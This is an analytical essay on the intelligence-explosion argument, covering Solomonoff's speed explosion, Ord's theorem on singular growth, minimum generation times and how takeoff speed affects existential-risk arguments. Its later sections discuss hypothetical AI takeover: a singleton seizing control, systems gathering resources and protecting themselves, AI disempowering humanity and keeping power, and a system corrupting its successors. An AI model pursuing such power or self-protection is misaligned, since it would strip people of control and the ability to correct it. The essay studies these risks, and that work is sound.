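"More intelligent than people" can mean more intelligent than one person or more capable than people working together with their tools. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) call an individual's cognitive capacity "intelligence" and the broader ability to solve problems, for instance with technology, "techne". Human techne has improved enormously over recorded history with little change in human intelligence.

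The distinction between individual intelligence and techne matters to Good's argument because no one designs an advanced computer chip unaided. Thousands of specialists do it with software, laboratories and the published work of earlier engineers. A machine could be more intelligent than each of them and still be unable to improve on what they produce together. To start a series of better machines, AI has to improve on its makers' combined skills, knowledge and tools (their techne), not just on their individual intelligence.

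Jebari and Lundborg argue that because techne varies more between people than intelligence does, machines would probably take a long time to surpass humans in it. If AI improves by 10% a year and the ablest person is twice as capable as the least able, AI takes about 7 years to go from the lowest human level to the highest. If the ablest person is 100 times as capable, it takes about 48 years. They conclude that the transition would be prolonged rather than explosive, and that human organisations could control AI.

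This is a good reason to expect no single moment at which AI overtakes humanity, but it doesn't help much in predicting how fast AI improves on the way or what happens afterwards. AI can also acquire techne much faster than a person can, because developers give their models existing software and published research and can run thousands of copies as a team. Physical tools such as chip factories are harder to copy, so AI may overtake human techne in software long before it does in manufacturing.

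## How fast must the improvement be, and what depends on its speed?

An argument can show that AI will eventually become superintelligent without showing that this will happen soon. Chalmers makes both claims in his amplification premise, but he counts generations rather than years in his proof, so "soon after" needs separate support. *What Improves, Who Drives It* similarly lists the time each generation takes as a separate condition for sustained acceleration.

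People who expect superintelligence to come soon disagree about what "soon" means. Chalmers settles on decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. Bostrom expects either a fast takeoff, which takes minutes, hours or days, or a moderate one, which takes months or years. These deadlines make very different demands on the earlier series of 49 generations with gains of 10%:

| Time from above-human AI to superintelligence | Average time available for each generation |
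|---|---|
| 50 years | About a year |
| 5 years | 37 days |
| 1 day | 29 minutes |

Someone could agree with Bostrom about the returns to intelligence and still find 29 minutes absurd. Even exponential growth can be too slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that AI systems that design their successors could cause an intelligence explosion if the rounds of design "proceed fast enough and do not quickly level off".

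### Solomonoff's four years

The best-known reason to expect short generations is Solomonoff's argument for a speed explosion. His model works as follows:

1. Computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' working time.
2. AI takes over the design work and runs on the computers it designs.
3. After the first doubling, the AI works twice as fast, so its next two years of work take one calendar year.
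4. Later doublings take six months, three months and so on.

The doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years in total. After n doublings, 4 − 4/2ⁿ years have passed, so the tenth doubling ends about 34 hours before the four years end, and infinitely many more fit into those 34 hours. The model does not predict when the four years begin. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Solomonoff expected self-improving AI to arrive between 1991 and 2045.

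Speed alone is not intelligence, so Chalmers also supposes that each new machine is 10% more intelligent than the last. Intelligence then also passes every finite level within the four years. He does not expect this to happen, because physics limits both speed and intelligence. The 49th generation would have to design and build its successor in about a fifth of a microsecond, the time light takes to travel less than 70 metres.

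Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make the new chips. The first three doublings take 24, 12 and 6 months, and every later one takes 3 months. From then on growth is exponential, at 16-fold a year.

| Rise in computing speed | Every doubling takes 2 years | Solomonoff's model | Solomonoff's model with a 3-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
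| 16-fold | 8 years | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
| 128-fold | 14 years | 3.97 years | 4.5 years |
| About 1,000-fold | 20 years | Just under 4 years | 5.25 years |
| About 1,000,000-fold | 40 years | Just under 4 years | 7.75 years |

The minimum generation length removes the infinity but still allows a very rapid rise. If each generation is also 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49 generations take 15 years, which easily meets Chalmers's deadline. With a minimum of ten years per generation, they would miss it. The time premise therefore depends on how short a generation can become, and the premises about returns and ceilings don't determine that.

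### Growth between exponential and infinite

Models of recursive self-improvement often use the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, where r is the returns exponent. In that equation, all growth faster than exponential is singular, meaning that A passes every finite level before some date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. He considers any rule dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) is always positive. At capability A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

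∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞.

Growth is singular exactly when this integral is finite. It is faster than exponential when f(A)/A rises without limit, which is a weaker requirement. Ord's example of growth that meets only the weaker requirement is dA/dt = A log A, where log is the natural logarithm. It can be solved in a few lines:

1. Let u = log A.
2. Then du/dt = (dA/dt)/A = log A = u.
3. So u grows exponentially, as u₀eᵗ.
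4. Since A = eᵘ, A grows as A₀ raised to the power eᵗ.

The exponent itself grows exponentially, so A eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential, yet it is finite at every date. The table compares three rules that all start at 2:

| Years | dA/dt = A | dA/dt = A log A | dA/dt = A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 3.1 | Infinite |
| 1 | 5.4 | 6.6 | – |
| 2 | 15 | 168 | – |
| 3 | 40 | 1.1 million | – |
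| 4 | 109 | 27 million billion | – |

A growth rate of A log A could describe AI research if A were the number of AI researchers and each contributed in proportion to log A because they learned a little from one another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, preferred this equation for similar reasons and thought a mathematical singularity unlikely. But few equations give growth that is faster than exponential but not singular. Replacing log A with (log A)² makes growth singular, and harder ideas or duplicated work could easily slow growth to exponential or below. If improvement were continuous, Ord would consider this intermediate kind of growth a minor case.

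### Ord's theorem

However, improvement happens in discrete rounds, because somebody has to train a model or make a chip before it can help with the next one. Suppose that capability, A, starts at 1 and that each round adds the square of its current value. Its successive levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. With one round a year, capability passes three million after five years but never becomes infinite, whereas in the continuous version, dA/dt = A², it becomes infinite after one year.

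A fixed generation time always rules out singular growth, because only finitely many rounds can finish before any date and each adds a finite amount. Ord then lets the generation time vary. Let Tₙ be the time that round n takes and ΔAₙ the gain it brings, and assume that both are positive. His theorem states that growth is singular if and only if:

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite sum, and
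- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to more than any finite number.

The proof has three parts:

1. Suppose the generation times have no finite sum. Then for any date, some finite number of rounds takes longer than the time available. Only finitely many rounds finish by that date, so capability is still finite.
2. Suppose the gains have a finite sum. Then capability never rises above the starting level plus that sum, however many rounds there are.
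3. Suppose the generation times add up to t∞ and the gains have no limit. For any level, some round takes capability past it. That round ends before t∞, because the later rounds also take time. So capability passes every level before t∞.

The total time can grow without limit even if generation times approach zero. If generation n takes 1/n years, the generations take 12 months, 6 months, 4 months, 3 months and so on. The third and fourth together take more than half a year, as do the next four, the next eight and so on, so the total keeps growing. It passes five years after 83 generations and ten years after 12,367. If generation n instead takes 1/2ⁿ years, the times are 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, and the total never exceeds one year.

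The roboticist Hans Moravec found that computers do not have to double in speed with each generation for Solomonoff's argument to work. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the generation times shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum. If it is only n times as fast, they shrink as 1/n, which is too slow for the sum to be finite.

Easily meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two processes. In the first, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The times have no finite sum, so growth is not singular. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The times have a finite sum and A still grows without bound, so growth is singular.

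But the theorem gives little reassurance about non-singular growth, which can be more alarming than singular growth. If both processes start at 1, the non-singular one reaches a 620-digit number in 25 months, while the singular one gains only about 69 in its first 50 years and becomes infinite after about 100 years.

### How short can a generation become?

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. The loops through which AI could improve AI differ in length. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, designing a better way to pretrain a model takes months, and rewriting the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools can take seconds. The quick loops affect only a small part of AI research, so they would probably run out of improvements while the slow ones stayed the same. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson also expected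 training time to reach a minimum in systems that repeatedly shorten their own training.

A minimum generation time leads to the sequence that Ord finds quite plausible:

- **Phase 0:** People do the research, and capability grows exponentially.
- **Phase 1:** AI does more and more of the work and shortens the generation time, so growth is faster than exponential.
- **Phase 2:** The generation time reaches its minimum, and capability grows exponentially again, but at a much higher rate.
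- **Phase 3:** Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Solomonoff's model with a three-month minimum passes through phases 1 and 2. Ord's sequence assumes each round multiplies capability by about the same factor. If each round adds a fixed amount instead, growth in phase 2 is only linear. If the gains shrink quickly, capability may level off before the generation time reaches its minimum. So the sequence is a reasonable forecast only if one already expects good returns.

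### Are continuous models wrong?

Modellers who use continuous equations can reply that real AI research does not happen in distinct rounds. A company changes its chips, data, training methods and software at different times, and small improvements arrive every week, so a smooth curve may describe the total improvement well. Ord accepts that a continuous model can work well enough when the steps are short. For example, when a microphone picks up sound from a loudspeaker 30 metres away, the feedback raises the volume in steps of about a tenth of a second.

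Even when rounds of improvement overlap, capability stays finite at every date if improvements always take some minimum time to have an effect. Suppose they take three months to reach the researchers who use them, so that today's rate of progress depends on the capability that existed three months ago. During any three months, the rate then depends only on levels reached before that period began. Those levels are finite, so capability stays finite too. It can become infinite in a finite time only if the delay shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

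A better reply is that defenders need only a large, finite rise. Ord points out that a hyperbolic curve can be a good model for a short time and still cover an enormous range of capability. Solomonoff's model exactly matches the version with a three-month minimum until speed has risen 16-fold. If the minimum were one day, they would match until speed had risen about 1,000-fold. The model would then be right to predict a thousandfold rise in just under four years, though wrong to predict infinite speed at four years. Chalmers likewise thinks the infinite case gives some reason to expect speed and intelligence to go far beyond the human level before reaching physical limits.

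This reply defends the conclusion convincingly, but it makes the evidence about minimum times more important. A continuous model has no minimum time, so it cannot predict whether the curve will bend after a 16-fold or a 1,000-fold rise.

### What measurements can settle

Nobody can tell whether growth is singular by measuring a finite part of it, because both of Ord's conditions concern what happens all the way to infinity. Fast growth in one range can make up for slow growth in another. Researchers can rule singular growth in or out only by assuming that a particular equation continues to hold beyond the measured range.

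A returns exponent measured at one level of capability cannot settle whether growth will be singular. Suppose capability A follows the rule dA/dt = A log A. The exponent measured at A = 148 is then 1.2. Growth would be singular if the rule were dA/dt = A^1.2, but it is not singular under the actual rule. A measured exponent below 1 is also inconclusive, because returns might improve later. Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for singular growth and one below 1 as some evidence against it.

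Shrinking doubling times can mislead in the same way. Suppose that AI improves once a year and that its score goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The average doubling times in the four years are 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. They halve each time, as in Solomonoff's model, and a forecaster who assumed that the halving would continue would expect infinite capability after 24 months. But every generation takes a year, so the score after 24 months is only 16. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.

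*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) also separates growth that becomes infinite by some date from very fast growth that does not, and it aims to provide tests using data on electricity, bandwidth and benchmark scores. A physical constraint can support a stronger conclusion than a growth curve. If every increase in capability needs more electricity, and the supply cannot exceed some limit, then capability cannot become infinite, whatever the curve looks like today. But such a test cannot show that growth will become infinite, and the resulting limit on capability may be far above the level at which AI becomes dangerous.

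For most practical purposes, only growth over a finite range matters. If capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the next and so on, it rises about 310-fold in a year. This growth is not singular, but a government that waited to find that out would act too late.

### The route from an explosion to a catastrophe

*Humanity in the Age of AI* treats the intelligence explosion as the foundational premise of the case that AI threatens human existence. This is true of the best-known version of that case, which comes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Thorstad's account of it can be set out like this:

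1. AI that improves itself will quickly become superintelligent.
2. Because this happens so quickly, a single project will probably pull far ahead and gain control of the world. Bostrom calls such a single ruling power a singleton.
3. A superintelligent system could have almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis).
4. Almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and protect itself (the instrumental convergence thesis).
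5. So, unless people take strong precautions, humanity may soon suffer an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential.

Speed matters in lines 1 and 2 but not in lines 3 and 4. In line 2, it determines whether a given head start is trivial or overwhelming. Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart. If capability doubles every two years, the leader is 1.2 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every three months, the leader is 4 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times.

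The calculation assumes that the rival cannot steal or copy the leader's work, and that the leader can turn capability into power without a long delay to build factories or weapons. Even so, the hope of such a lead may encourage a race. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that the prospect of a strategic monopoly could tempt states to start recursive self-improvement despite the danger.

### Arguments that do without the explosion

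Some writers argue, without relying on an intelligence explosion, that AI poses an existential risk. Thorstad welcomes this, but thinks they face three hurdles that Bostrom and Yudkowsky avoid.

If AI improves more slowly, it is harder to show that one system will take control, because rivals have time to catch up and people have time to learn how the systems behave and respond. A defender of the argument could drop that claim and argue instead that many AI systems would fail in the same way, perhaps because they are copies of one model. But the defender would have to explain why the systems would act together, and why people would not notice the problem in some of them before it spread to the rest.

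It is also harder to show that less powerful systems could cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad's example is a 2021 argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. While Bostrom relies on "cognitive superpowers", Carlsmith relies on more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, earning money, coordinating, influencing people and gaining access to weapons. Thorstad objects that Carlsmith does not argue at length that these abilities would let AI permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He adds that even using every existing nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

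The demand for more detail is fair, since a financial crash or a misfired missile would not end humanity. The comparison with nuclear weapons is less convincing, because survivors can rebuild after a nuclear war ends, while AI systems that had taken control could keep people from regaining it. Permanent disempowerment does not require killing everyone. Carlsmith's argument therefore depends on AI being able to *keep* power, which may take less destructive force but more lasting control.

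Finally, Thorstad argues that slower progress makes the threat more distant and action less urgent. Safety methods designed for today's AI might be useless for a later kind, just as methods for older, rule-based expert systems might not help with neural networks. Future generations may also be richer and better informed.

The speed requirement is less demanding than it was, because how fast AI improves is a separate question from when it becomes dangerous. Slow improvement that starts now can reach a dangerous level before fast improvement that starts in 2060. AI already does much of the work of building AI, so someone who rejects an intelligence explosion can no longer assume that powerful AI is far off.

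Speed also matters to people who expect good outcomes. Thorstad gives the example of windfall clauses, which would require technology companies to share profits above a certain level. These clauses would be among the most important policies in the world if AI soon made a few companies richer than the rest of the economy, but less urgent, though still worth having, if progress is slower. Similarly, someone who hopes future technology will revive preserved brains has more reason to pay for preservation if the technology is likely to arrive before the preservation company goes out of business.

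### A tenfold speed-up

AI research could become dangerously fast even if the shape of the growth curve never changed. Ord imagines that AI changes the curve of progress from A(t) to A(10t), so that each year brings a decade of ordinary progress. If capability would have doubled every year, it now doubles ten times a year, which is about a thousandfold annual increase. Growth in this example is exponential both before and after the speedup, so a test for faster-than-exponential growth could miss the speedup once the change was complete.

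Ord gives several reasons why such a speed-up might be dangerous, none of which requires capability to become infinite:

- AI capabilities may advance faster than safety research, decisions within companies and society's ability to respond.
- Each new model may be so much more capable than the last that people have no chance to learn from the harm done by models in between.
- A leader's advantage over a rival a few months behind grows. After a tenfold speed-up, a three-month lead is worth 30 months of ordinary progress.
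- A single system with harmful goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

These reasons support concern about a speed-up, but they aren't enough to predict a catastrophe. If AI progress were ten times faster, AI would make 20 years' worth of ordinary progress in the two years it might take to pass a new safety law. But some responses might speed up too, since AI can also help with safety research. The danger depends on how much slower the responses are than the advances they address.

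The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini of Rutgers University–Newark took a similar position in his talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* at AIH Lab's 2024 workshop *The Linguistic and Cognitive Capacities of LLMs*. He accepted that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but argued that recursive self-improvement could credibly change what AI can do enough to matter for safety within a short time.

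Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson developed this defence in *Rebooting the singularity* (2025). They distinguish a weak singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak one is nearly as worrying for safety, has much better arguments for it and faces weaker objections. If they are right, refuting only the strong hypothesis leaves most of the reason for concern. They also defend the strong hypothesis, using evidence about machine learning and a mathematical model.

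An online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity* shows why the difference matters. The paper's mathematical model assumes by default that doubling effective computing power doubles the number of AI researchers. A commenter objected that human researchers each bring new ideas, training and backgrounds, while copies of one AI system are identical. Kirk-Giannini replied by imagining that a laboratory could duplicate Ava, a talented researcher. Her copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a laboratory that kept hiring people would have to accept less and less able ones. The commenter agreed that a few copies of Ava would raise output roughly in proportion, but thought that a large company made up only of her copies would share all her blind spots and become a "groupthink factory".

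Both views are plausible, and they differ mainly about very large numbers of copies. Acceleration can be sustained only if extra copies remain useful as their number grows. A one-off speed-up requires much less, since a laboratory with 1,000 researchers would still gain a great deal from a million copies that did the work of only 10,000 people.

Governments could also limit the speed of improvement. Ord mentions caps on how much capability may rise in a month and compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels. A monthly cap would need an agreed numerical scale of capability, which does not exist. A pause would be easier to define, because it could begin when a system passed a specified test, such as completing a research project without help.
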